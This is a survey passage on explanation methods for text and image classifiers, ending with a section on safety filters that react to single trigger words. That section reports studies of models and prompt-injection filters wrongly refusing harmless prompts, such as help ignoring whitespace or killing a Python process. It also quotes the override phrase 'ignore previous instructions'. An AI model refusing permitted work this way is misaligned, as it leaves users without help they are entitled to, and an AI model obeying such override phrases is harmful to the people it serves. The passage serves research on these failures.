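The result is a tree with a score at each node. For "not very good", the search first joins "very" to "good", and the phrase gets a strongly positive score. It then adds "not", and the score becomes negative. For images, the search adds neighbouring pixels instead of words.

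Such a tree can show where a prediction goes wrong. One LSTM labelled a negative film review positive. The tree gave a positive score to "a great ensemble cast" and a negative score to a longer phrase saying that the cast could not lift the film out of the ordinary. Both scores were correct, and the mistake appeared only where the two phrases joined, which suggests that the network had learned a false interaction between them. In a hockey photograph that a network labelled "puck", the search found the player's skates as well as the puck, and "puck" scored higher than the other classes only when the two regions merged.

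Singh and colleagues also tested the trees with people. They made weaker copies of their networks by scrambling some of the weights, which cut the film-review network's accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. People who saw the trees could identify the more accurate network of a pair, and they ranked the trees as more trustworthy than earlier kinds of explanation.

The search can group two neighbouring words with high scores even if the model treats them independently, because it subtracts the score of the shorter group but not the score of the word it adds. If "funny" and "clever" each score +2 and the model adds them up, joining them still raises the score by 2. Because groups grow by one neighbour at a time, the search may also miss a combination of distant words, or reach it only after adding every word in between.

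### Taking the rest of the sentence out of a phrase's score

To measure how two phrases interact, we need to know what each would score without the other. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, pointed out that contextual decomposition doesn't provide these scores. Its $\beta$ is supposed to come from the phrase alone, but the formula for curved functions contains $\gamma$.

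In the earlier example, the phrase got 1.5 with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = -1$. If the rest of the sentence changes so that $\gamma = 1$, the same phrase gets ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2. Singh and colleagues removed $\gamma$ from this formula, but their method splits each bias between the two parts in proportion to their sizes, so the score still depends on the other words. Suppose the bias is 1 and the phrase contributes 2. If the other words contribute −2, the phrase gets half of the bias and scores 2.5. If they contribute 6, it gets a quarter and scores 2.25.

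Jin and colleagues' remedy is to replace the neighbouring words with plausible alternatives and average the results. Let $s$ be the model's score for a class, $p$ the phrase, and $\delta$ the $N$ words around it. A language model proposes replacements $\hat{x}_\delta$ that fit the phrase and the rest of the sentence. The phrase's score is then

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\bigl[s(x_{-\delta};\, \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p;\, \hat{x}_\delta)\bigr].$$

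The first term is the sentence's score after the words around the phrase are replaced, and the second is its score with the phrase also masked. The experiments used 20 samples and replaced ten words around each phrase.

In "The film is very interesting", the language model might replace "interesting" with "funny" or "dull". If masking "very" lowers the positive score by 0.5 next to "interesting" and by 0.7 next to "funny", but raises it by 0.6 next to "dull", its score is the average, (0.5 + 0.7 − 0.6) / 3 = 0.2. This small score makes sense because "very" has little sentiment of its own. The phrase "very interesting" gets a score in the same way, and subtracting the scores of its two words shows what the combination adds.

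This procedure, called sampling and occlusion, works with any model. Jin and colleagues also built the sampling step into contextual decomposition. They compared the scores for an LSTM and the transformer BERT with human sentiment ratings of phrases from film reviews.

| Method | Correlation on BERT | Correlation on the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition | 0.60 | 0.57 |
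| A SHAP method based on gradients | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Feeding the phrase to the model by itself | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Singh and colleagues' version | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Original contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The older decompositions worked well on LSTMs but badly on BERT, so their earlier success was a poor guide to how they would do on later networks. On the LSTM, giving the model only the phrase worked about as well as the sampling methods. The SHAP method, although additive, nearly matched one of the two sampling methods on both networks. Sampling and occlusion was clearly ahead only on BERT, where people who compared explanations of the model's predictions also ranked it above the SHAP method and Singh and colleagues' version.

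A second test compared word scores with the weights of a linear classifier. This test favours scores that ignore context, because a linear classifier gives a word the same weight in every sentence. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe a model's average behaviour, but argue that arranging them in a tree still explains a single prediction. The tree shows how phrases combine, but each phrase's score partly reflects how the model behaves on artificial sentences.

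Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, took the opposite approach and kept phrase scores additive. Networks that read one word at a time carry over a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the old state when they read word $t$. The method credits each word with what it added, reduced by whatever the network later forgot. If the state $h_t$ is a single number that serves as the class score, word $t$ gets

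$$S_t = (h_t - \alpha_t h_{t-1}) \prod_{k > t} \alpha_k.$$

Suppose the state is −1 after "not" and +2 after "not bad", and the network keeps half of its old state when it reads "bad". "Not" gets ½ × (−1) = −0.5, and "bad" gets 2 − ½ × (−1) = 2.5. The phrase gets their sum, +2. With this method, a phrase's score always equals the sum of its words' scores, so word and phrase scores can't conflict. But "bad" gets a large positive score only because it comes after "not", and the scores don't show that the two words interacted.

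### Using phrase scores to correct a classifier

Context-free scores have a practical use in hate speech detection. Hateful posts often mention particular groups, so a classifier can learn to treat words such as "Muslim" or "black" as evidence of hate. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa that BERT classified as hate speech.

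Deleting the group names from the data would stop this, but it would also remove information that the classifier needs. An insult may be hateful only when it is aimed at a group. Kennedy and colleagues therefore kept the names and added a penalty during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}'$ is the usual training error, $S$ is a list of group names, $\phi(w)$ is the sampling-and-occlusion score of a name $w$ in the post, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because $\phi$ averages over neighbouring words, the penalty discourages the classifier from reacting to a name in the same way in every context, but the classifier can still react to the name in combination with particular words.

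They trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, of which people had labelled 2,027 as hateful. They tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained one of 25 group names. They assumed that none of the articles was hateful, so they counted every flagged article as an error. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags.

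| Training method | F1 on Gab posts | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 77.8% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4% | 89.8% |
| Penalty on plain occlusion scores, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 64.1% | 89.4% |
| Penalty on sampled scores, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 69.5% | 83.2% |
| Penalty on sampled scores, $\alpha = 1$ | 66.7% | 90.1% |

With the stronger penalty, the error rate on news articles fell from 22.2% to 9.9%, while F1 fell by only 1.2 points. Deleting the names reduced the errors about as much but lowered F1 by 4.5 points. Plain occlusion masks a name in its original context, so penalizing it also discourages useful combinations. That may be why it gave a lower F1 than penalizing the sampled scores did, at similar accuracy on news. But the gap is only 2.6 points, and F1 typically varied by about 3 points between training runs.

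On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, there was less room for improvement because the ordinary classifier was already 92.3% accurate on news articles that contained the ten most relevant names. The stronger penalty raised this accuracy to 95.4%, with almost no change in F1.

After training with the penalty, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by importance. This is weak evidence of success, because training pushed the word's importance score towards zero. The news articles are a better test, because the classifier never saw them in training.

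Kennedy and colleagues took their list of names from the words with the largest weights in a simpler classifier, so their experiment shows that it helps to separate a word from its context, but not that it helps to discover groups automatically.

### Dividing the input from the top down

A search that starts with single words or pixels takes a lot of computation when there are many of them, so Singh and colleagues started with patches of 14 by 14 pixels in photographs. A search can instead start with large pieces and divide only those that matter.

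The Owen value from game theory adapts the Shapley value to grouped inputs. It averages each unit's contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group are added consecutively. Suppose a review contains "not bad or dull", and a classifier gives 12 points if "not" is present with at least one of "bad" and "dull", and 0 points otherwise.

| Groups | "Not" | "Bad" | "Dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
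| None (Shapley value) | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| "Not" with "bad"; "dull" separate | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| "Bad" with "dull"; "not" separate | 6 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, "dull" is added either before both of the other words or after both. It gets zero because "not" is not yet there to combine with in the first case, and "dull" adds nothing new in the second. The classifier treats "bad" and "dull" exactly alike, but their scores differ because of the grouping.

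PartitionSHAP applies the same idea to a tree of groups within groups. According to the documentation of SHAP, the exact calculation takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of inputs if the tree is balanced, whereas other exact methods take exponentially many. For 1,024 inputs, that is about a million steps instead of a number with more than 300 digits. With a limited budget, the method stops dividing some branches and gives every token in a cluster the same score. (A contributor on GitHub notes that the result is strictly a Winter value, the version of the Owen value for nested groups.)

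However, PartitionSHAP's tree doesn't come from the model. For images, PartitionSHAP cuts along horizontal and vertical lines. ShapBPT's *Theory and intuition* describes an alternative that merges neighbouring regions according to the content of the image, which follows objects better but still ignores the classifier. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) warn in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* that the Owen value's performance depends critically on the groups. PartitionSHAP supports only part of the case for model-derived units, because the model's behaviour can determine which branches are worth dividing but not where their boundaries lie.

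### Long texts

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar search to documents. Its method, MExGen, is designed for models that summarise texts or answer questions about them. MExGen uses grammar software to divide a document into sentences, phrases and words. It first scores the sentences, then divides a few important ones and scores the resulting mixture of words and whole sentences. Users can choose which sentences to divide, or stop at the sentence level.

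Suppose an article has 40 sentences of 25 words each. Removing one word at a time would take 1,000 runs of the model, while removing one sentence at a time takes 40. If the user then divides three of the sentences into words, scoring those 75 words and the other 37 sentences takes another 112 runs, for a total of 152.

Attribution needs a number, but a summary is text, so MExGen can use the average log probability that the model gives to its original summary. For a single-word answer, this is the usual log probability of a class. If a company doesn't reveal probabilities, MExGen can use the similarity between the new summary and the original instead.

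The scoring rules keep the number of runs proportional to the number of units. One rule, L-Shapley, comes from the paper by Chen and colleagues that discussed "not heartwarming". It varies only the units near the one being scored, on the assumption that distant words rarely interact. Another is a version of LIME that takes around ten samples per unit and hides only a few units at a time.

In tests on summaries and questions, these versions were more faithful to the models than PartitionSHAP and the LIME method in the Captum library. The researchers gave Captum's method the same sentences, phrases and words, and at least as many runs, so its lower faithfulness came from how it scored those units.

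MExGen uses grammar to set the boundaries of its units, so it can't detect when a model has combined words across them. Supporters of human-chosen units could fairly say that it is their own method with an efficient search.

### Very large images

Tissue slides for cancer diagnosis can be more than 100,000 pixels wide, and a tumour may cover a tiny part of one. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) presented a top-down method for such images, called Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR).

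WaFR divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid, covers each of the 16 squares in turn and records how much the classifier's score changes. It then divides every square whose change is more than a quarter of the largest change into four, covers each smaller square, and continues until the squares reach a minimum size. WaFR covers a square by replacing its pixels with the average colours from a coarse 16 × 16 grid over the whole image. This removes fine detail but keeps broad areas of colour, so WaFR could miss a classifier's reliance on broad colour.

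The cost follows from counting runs of the classifier, known as passes. The original image takes one, the first 16 squares take 16, and each opened square takes four more. If the image has side $L$ and the smallest squares have side $w$, the number of levels is

$$\ell = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{L}{4w} \right\rceil,$$

and if the search opens at most $k$ squares at each level, it needs at most

$$17 + 4k\ell$$

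passes. An image 8,192 pixels wide starts with squares of 2,048 pixels. Halving their side seven times gives 16 pixels, so there are seven levels. With one square opened at each, the limit is 17 + 4 × 7 = 45 passes. Covering every 16-pixel square in turn would take 512 × 512 + 1 = 262,145.

| Smallest squares | Levels | One square opened per level | Ten opened per level | Every square covered in turn |
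|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 7 | 45 | 297 | 262,145 |
| 8 pixels | 8 | 49 | 337 | 1,048,577 |

Danese and colleagues use 8 pixels. Doubling the width of the image adds only one level, or $4k$ passes, but the saving depends on $k$, the number of squares opened per level, staying small. In tissue images 8,192 pixels wide, the average number opened per level rose from 3.3 near the top to 27.4 near the bottom, because a tumour covers many small squares.

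After the search, WaFR uses another 127 passes to rank the areas it didn't divide. It covers a random selection of patches from a 16 × 16 grid in each pass, then fits a linear model to the results of all the passes. The final map ranks the small squares that raised the class score above everything else. Its scores are a ranking and don't add up to the prediction.

### How well it finds the evidence

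The researchers first trained networks to detect a small checkerboard among other patterns. WaFR's highest-scoring pixel was on the checkerboard in at least 99.5% of images, even when the image was 8,192 pixels wide. At that width, WaFR used an average of 188 to 222 passes, depending on the network. With about the same number of passes, RISE, which covers random areas, succeeded in 25% of images, and HiPe, an earlier top-down search, in 3.6%. In images 512 pixels wide, HiPe did slightly better than WaFR (99.9% against 99.6%), so WaFR's advantage over HiPe depends on image size.

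People had marked the defects in two sets of factory photographs. On average, 64.8% of WaFR's positive score fell inside a box around the defect in one set, and 89.5% in the other. The best figures for other methods that cover parts of the image were 42.9% and 74.5%. WaFR benefits from giving no positive score to areas it didn't divide. When the researchers kept the scores for those areas, its figures fell to 62.0% and 86.5%, which were still the highest.

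On sections of tissue slides, PartitionSHAP put slightly more of its score around the tumour (24.4% against 22.0%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Two other methods were better at ranking tumour pixels above the surrounding tissue.

WaFR did best on whole slides, which had between 1.0 and 5.5 billion pixels. The classifier reads a slide in patches of 224 pixels, so the search stopped at single patches. Danese and colleagues measured how reliably the scores ranked tumour patches above nearby healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. WaFR reached 0.949 across 45 slides with tumours, and its highest-scoring patch was at least half tumour on 40 of them.

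WaFR's closest rival, h-Shap, which calculates Shapley values for quarters of the image, scored 0.917 on the 31 of these slides that it finished within 40,000 passes. WaFR took a median of 178 passes and h-Shap took 24,151. On the slides both methods finished, WaFR's ranking score was only about 0.03 higher, so its main advantage is speed.

Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations and gradients, located tumours better than WaFR on these slides. Removing the patches Grad-CAM ranked highest also lowered the tumour score more than removing WaFR's top patches. An analyst with access to the network's internals would therefore have little reason to choose WaFR for this classifier. WaFR's advantage is that it needs only the classifier's outputs.

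Most of these tests compare the scores with areas that people marked, which may not be the areas the classifier used. If a classifier relied on a stain beside the tumour, an accurate explanation would do badly on them. This objection applies less to the checkerboard test, because the researchers kept only images in which removing the pattern changed the network's decision.

WaFR also finds important locations without identifying which ones act as a group. In one simulation, the score depended on the weakest of 16 targets, so all of them had to be present. The search found 98.8% of the targets, but a map of separate squares doesn't show that they work only together.

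### Evidence that appears twice

Suppose an image contains two identical tumours, and a classifier outputs 1 if it detects at least one. Covering just one tumour doesn't change the output, because the other is still visible. If the tumours lie in different starting squares, covering any single square has no effect, so the search divides neither. If they lie in the same square, covering it hides both and changes the output, so the search divides it. The search continues until a division separates the tumours, and then it misses both.

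Real classifiers rarely give a change of exactly zero. WaFR compares each change with the largest at that level, so it opens at least one square unless every change is zero. In the paper's illustrations of this failure, WaFR found one copy of a pattern when there were two, and one when there were four. In larger tests with two or four copies, WaFR, h-Shap, RISE and simple covering each found between 29% and 70% of the copies.

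The random covering at the end helps because it hides many patches at once. With two copies, each hidden half the time, the average output is 1 when the first copy is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. The linear model can so give both copies a positive effect, though only at the resolution of the coarse grid. This may be why WaFR still had the best overall pixel ranking in the tests with duplicates.

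Shapley and Owen values avoid the problem in principle, because they also measure what each copy adds when the other is absent. Each copy adds 1 if it is added before the other and 0 if it is added after, so each gets ½. A top-down search could get similar information by covering squares in pairs. That would take 120 extra passes for the 16 starting squares, but the 262,144 squares of 16 pixels form about 34 billion pairs. If there were a third copy, the search would have to cover three squares at once.

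## The case for a short list of keywords or variables

Most of the methods described so far give every unit a score, however small. Supporters of sparse explanations prefer to name only a few units, because a person cannot check thousands of reasons for a decision.

*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) argues for short lists using the example of a classifier that keeps advertisements off pornographic web pages and has a vocabulary of 73,730 words. If the publisher of a blocked page complains, someone has to find out why it was blocked. Thousands of scores wouldn't help much, and even the ten highest wouldn't show which words together led to the decision. For one page, Martens and Provost instead listed six words, including "welcome", "enter" and "adult", whose removal would stop the classifier from calling the page pornographic. "Welcome" makes sense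 as a reason because such sites often greet visitors with a page asking them to confirm their age.

The law may also call for short explanations. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) cites Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken".

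### Four meanings of "the keywords"

Suppose a spam filter checks for only three words. It adds 2.0 to a message's score for "free" and 1.5 for "winner", subtracts 1.0 for "meeting", and subtracts 1.2 from every score. If the total is above zero, the filter marks the message as spam. A message with all three words scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 1.2 = 1.3, so it is marked as spam. Someone who asks for the keywords behind that decision could be asking any of four questions.

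| Question | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Which word adds most to the score? | "free" |
| What is the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision? | "free" alone, or "winner" alone |
| What is the smallest set of words that guarantees the decision? | "free" and "winner" together |
| Which single word would a trained model pick to predict the decision? | possibly "winner" |

"Free" makes the largest contribution, but deleting either "free" or "winner" changes the decision. With "meeting" still in the message, the score falls to −0.7 without "free" and to −0.2 without "winner", so neither word guarantees the decision by itself. The two together guarantee it, because the score is then at least 1.3 with or without "meeting".

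To find the best single clue, researchers can train a second model, called a selector, on many messages. They call the words it picks a rationale. The selector's choice for one message depends on what the other messages contain. For example, "free" is an unreliable sign of spam because people often ask whether someone is free for a meeting, and a message with just "free" and "meeting" scores −0.2. If "winner" rarely appears with "meeting", the selector will learn to pick "winner", although "free" contributes more.

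None of the four answers includes "meeting", even though that word lowered the score by 1.0. A short list of reasons for a decision can hide the evidence against it.

### Words whose removal changes the decision

Martens and Provost define an explanation by removal. If $C$ is the classifier and $D$ the document, an explanation is a set $E$ of the document's words such that

$$C(D \setminus E) \neq C(D),$$

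while removing only some of the words in $E$ leaves the class unchanged. "Free" and "winner" together are therefore not an explanation of the spam decision, because removing either one is enough.

A page with 500 different words has about 255 billion sets of five, so nobody can try them all. Martens and Provost use a search that follows the most promising sets:

1. Remove each word by itself, and report any word whose removal changes the class.
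2. Among the sets that did not change the class, take the one whose removal lowered the score most.
3. Try adding each of the document's other words to that set, and report any combination that changes the class.
4. Skip combinations that contain an explanation already found, and repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 30 times.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the first list this search finds is as short as possible. The search removes words in order of their contribution until the score falls to the threshold. If that takes six words, no five words could have been enough, because no five lower the score more than the top five. The removal test also sets the length of a list of top contributions, which would otherwise be an arbitrary number, such as ten.

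Other classifiers have no such guarantee. Martens and Provost checked for shorter lists by replacing words in an explanation with a smaller number of other words. They found a shorter list for less than 1% of explanations, but they could try only a limited number of replacements.

The method can explain why the filter blocked a message, but not why it let one through, because removing words from an innocent message usually doesn't get it blocked. As Martens and Provost point out, a message often gets through because it contains none of the many word combinations that would have led the filter to block it.

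*Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data* (2016) presents removal sets and Shapley values as alternatives, but they can give completely different results for the same word. In the earlier "not bad" example, deleting either word makes the score negative, so "bad" alone fully explains the positive label by the removal test, although its Shapley value is zero. The results differ because the removal test covers only deletions from the complete phrase.

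### Words that guarantee the decision

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, study lists that guarantee a decision. A set $S$ of variables qualifies if every possible input $y$ that matches the original input $x$ on those variables gets the same decision:

$$y_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(y) = f(x),$$

and if no smaller part of $S$ would do.

In one example, a lender approves an applicant who is over 20 and wants the money for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than $50,000 in the bank. One applicant is 30, wants the money for education, and has a credit score of 750 and a balance of $60,000. Three lists each guarantee approval: age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. An applicant who saw only the first list couldn't tell whether the credit score had played any part.

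Removal gives a longer list for the same decision. The applicant would lose the loan only after three changes: a worse credit score, a lower balance, and either a different age or a different purpose. In the spam example, removal gave the shorter list, with one word to remove and two to guarantee the decision. The two lists can differ in length because, by definition, any change that reverses a decision has to break every guarantee of it.

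Biradar and colleagues combine rival lists into a score for each variable. One of their measures counts the lists that contain a variable, which gives all four variables a 1. Another gives longer lists less weight, so age and purpose get ½ each while credit score and balance get 1 each. The second measure is more informative here, but the applicant who wanted a short list again gets a score for every variable.

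Guarantees also work better for tables than for text. Suppose the spam filter also used a fourth word, "invoice", with a weight of −1.5. The message doesn't contain it, but if it did, the score would fall from 1.3 to −0.2. "Free" and "winner" would therefore no longer guarantee the decision, and the list would have to include the absence of "invoice". With a vocabulary of 73,730 words, such a list could contain thousands of absent words. For most common types of model, finding even one list that guarantees the decision is also computationally intractable in general.

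### Charging for each variable

Another way to get a short list is to fit a score to every unit and charge for the scores that aren't zero. The most direct charge counts them, but with $p$ variables there are $2^p$ possible subsets to compare. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the weights instead:

$$\text{error} + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list. Suppose someone fits such a model to the spam filter's scores on sample messages, where each word appears in half the messages, independently of the other words. The penalty then moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, and any weight that reaches zero stays there. If that amount is 1.2, the weights of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 become 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and "meeting" drops off the list. A penalty on squared weights would divide them all by the same number, so none would reach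 zero.

The L1 penalty distorts the weights it keeps. In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used it only to choose the units, then fitted the chosen ones again without it. This restores the weights of 2.0 and 1.5. But the dropped word "meeting" was lowering the average score by 0.5, and the new fit moves that effect into the constant, which goes from −1.2 to −1.7. The shorter explanation therefore no longer accounts exactly for the decision, since it adds up to 1.8 for a message that scored 1.3.

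Vidal and Ferry (2026) write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that L1 penalties give only weak, indirect control over how many variables a model uses in one common family of classifiers. Controlling that number directly has become more practical. They describe a 2026 method for linear regression that handles up to 100,000 variables with thousands of samples, although the problem remains hard in general.

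### What counts as short

A pure tone lasting one second has a single frequency, but at telephone quality it fills thousands of time points. The opposite is true of a click, which occupies one time point but contains every frequency. An explanation of the same tone detector can therefore list a single frequency or thousands of time points, depending on which variables it uses.

The same problem arises with word embeddings. If each word enters a network as 300 numbers, an L1 penalty on the numbers could set 290 of them to zero for every word, and every word would still be on the list. The penalty has to treat each word's 300 numbers as a group to produce a short list of words.

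Counts of different units are hard to compare too. In experiments by Goethals and colleagues, explanations averaged about 1.1 words for political slant and about 2.2 sentences for sentiment. Those 2.2 sentences could contain 40 words. Supporters of short lists can reply that the reader should choose the units first and then look for the shortest list in those units. This is sensible, but then sparsity can't help anyone choose the units.

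### Synonyms and rival lists

A reviewer who likes a film usually says so more than once. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives the example "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age". The classifier still labels this sentence positive with a confidence of 1.0 after the removal of any single word, so a test that deletes words one at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

Removal sets can in principle handle this by moving on to pairs of words. But the search by Martens and Provost uses the score changes from single removals to choose which pairs to try, and here those changes are close to zero. The top-down image search WaFR had the same weakness with duplicate patterns.

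Sparse models fitted to real data are hard to interpret when variables are correlated. If "free" and "winner" always appear together in the training messages, their effects can't be separated. Weights of 3.5 and 0, 0 and 3.5, or 1.75 each would give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty. A method that minimizes the number of variables would keep one word and drop the other, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the dropped word was irrelevant. LIME avoids this problem by switching words on and off independently, but this creates messages that nobody would write.

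Goethals and colleagues show how common rival lists can be. They had two language models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, each write ten articles per news headline, and a classifier judged whether each article leaned right. The researchers chose headlines that usually led to right-leaning articles, then replaced words in the headline with underscores until fewer than half of the articles leaned right. They stopped after finding five explanations for a headline. Llama averaged 3.1 explanations per headline and OLMo 4.8, most of them a single word.

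Some of these may be accidents, because ten articles is a small sample. If a headline leads to a right-leaning article 60% of the time, four or fewer out of ten will lean right in about one batch in six, even if the headline stays the same. For a 12-word headline, we would expect about two false explanations. More runs would reduce the problem, and the researchers used 100 per prompt when they studied toxic output.

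When different short lists are real alternatives to each other, the problem remains even with unlimited runs. A reader who sees only one list will tend to take it for the whole reason, but showing all of them loses some of the brevity that made a short list attractive.

### Selectors that give the answer away

Searching for a list separately for each input is slow, but a trained selector can produce one in a single step. L2X, a method from 2018, trains two networks together. The selector takes the whole input and picks a limited number of units, and the predictor predicts the class from those units alone. INVASE, a similar method, penalizes each selected unit instead of setting a fixed limit. Both methods train the selector and predictor to make the predictions accurate.

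*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) used L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The predictor then classified 96% of the digits correctly from that pixel. One pixel's value can't contain enough information to distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had already classified the digit using the full image, and it encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it chose.

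The same trick works with text. A selector could pick the first word of every spam message and the second word of every other message. The predictor would learn to classify every message correctly using only the position of the selected word, but the word itself would not help a reader understand the classification.

Jethani and colleagues prove that training can favour encoding the class in the choice of variables. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many variables as classes, and longer selections are penalised more, then the best solution never selects more than one variable. A short list with high accuracy is therefore no evidence of a good explanation, because this encoding also produces short lists with high accuracy.

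Selectors can also leave out a variable that matters for everyone. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. Suppose a heart scan best predicts survival in patients with abnormal troponin, while a chest X-ray is more useful for patients with normal troponin. The selector can pick the scan for the first group and the X-ray for the second. This choice encodes whether troponin was abnormal, so the predictor can use that information without troponin appearing on the list.

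Their check, EVAL-X, uses a separate evaluator. They train it on inputs with variables hidden at random, regardless of content, and then show it only the variables the selector picked. The evaluator was not trained on the code, so it has to rely on the pixel itself. A new model trained on the selector's choices would not expose the problem, because it could learn the code too. Their method, REAL-X, trains the selector against an independent evaluator of this kind from the start.

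Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a selector to pick sentences from language model prompts in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. They first train a scoring model to judge how well a prompt and a response fit together. The selector then learns to pick the prompt sentences that fit the response and leave out those that don't, with an L1 penalty on how much it picks. The scoring model stays fixed during each of the selector's updates, and any later adjustment to it uses the language model's new answers to the shortened prompts. This makes it harder for the selector and the scoring model to develop a code. But the selected sentences explain the scoring model's judgments, so they reflect the language model's behaviour only as far as the scoring model does.

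### Safety classifiers that react to single words

Keywords are most useful when the classifier itself depends on them, as some safety systems do. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Many attacks contain phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model with one such defence, StruQ, refused ordinary documentation about how to ignore whitespace when comparing files.

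In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how far words typical of attacks explain false alarms. They gave five filters 113 harmless prompts, each containing three such words, and then the same prompts without them.

| Filter | Rejected with the trigger words | Rejected without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
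| PromptGuard2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The keywords account for most of PromptGuard2's false alarms and over half of ProtectAIv2's, but almost none of Deepset's. A keyword list would therefore explain the first two filters' errors well but would be misleading for Deepset. This comparison is more reliable than the paper's headline claim that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. That figure compares different sets of prompts, and the prompts with triggers had three trigger words each.

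Some newer filters also wrongly flag harmless prompts more often when they contain more trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. LLaDA-Guard flagged none in either group.

Deleting a word can damage a sentence or change its meaning. In the best recent test, *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) avoided this by using synonyms. They took harmless prompts that language models tended to refuse and chose one word in each by deleting words and measuring the effect on the model's internal activations. They then replaced the chosen word with a synonym that had no association with harm, and a separate judge checked that the meaning stayed the same. Eight models from four families answered the same rewritten prompts, ten times each.

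Replacing that one word lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points, which is consistent with no effect. This is strong evidence that individual words cause some refusals, because the request stayed the same. But even the largest drop was only 28 points, which is evidence that refusals can't be reduced to single words.

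Sometimes a combination of words triggers a refusal. *The Autonomy Tax* describes another defence that let a model follow instructions to override timeout settings but made it refuse to give guidance on how to "bypass certificate validation in development environments". The trigger was "bypass" together with security vocabulary. An explanation that named only "bypass" would wrongly predict refusals in other contexts.

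A keyword can also correct a broader explanation, such as that a model is reacting to the group a sentence mentions. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly labelled 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, against at most 3.6% for other groups. Eight of the 13 errors involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and the test included such sentences only for some groups. When the wording was the same for every group, the differences in false alarms shrank towards zero.

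Attribution methods can help find trigger words. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) marked the words in harmless prompts that they expected to cause refusals. On Llama 3.1, SHAP matched these marks with an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients with 0.76 and deleting one token at a time with 0.71. But the marked words are those that people found suspicious, so a method could score well by highlighting alarming words that the model ignored.

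Yuan and colleagues then used the SHAP results to reduce refusals. On Llama 3.1, rephrasing prompts to avoid the flagged words raised compliance with harmless requests from 91.6% to 98.7%, and with unsafe requests from 68.5% to 70.0%. Reducing an older model's attention to the words, in Llama 2, raised compliance with harmless requests from 86.8% to 96.4%, but it also raised compliance with unsafe ones much more than rephrasing had, from 28.5% to 44.0%. The same words evidently also helped the model recognise requests it should refuse.

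In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared trigger words across 25 models and found that models from the same family often shared them. "Sneak" and the word piece "ians" were frequent triggers for both Qwen and Gemma models. These lists are weaker evidence than the synonym test. The scores come from small classifiers that the researchers trained to imitate each model's refusals, and they divided each score by how common the word is in English. A word a hundred times rarer therefore gets a hundred times the score for the same measured effect.

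Word-level explanations may also help prevent such errors. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a filter trained on labels for individual words as well as whole prompts. In most cases, it raised fewer false alarms on harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, than a version trained on the prompt labels alone.

### Building the classifier from a few variables

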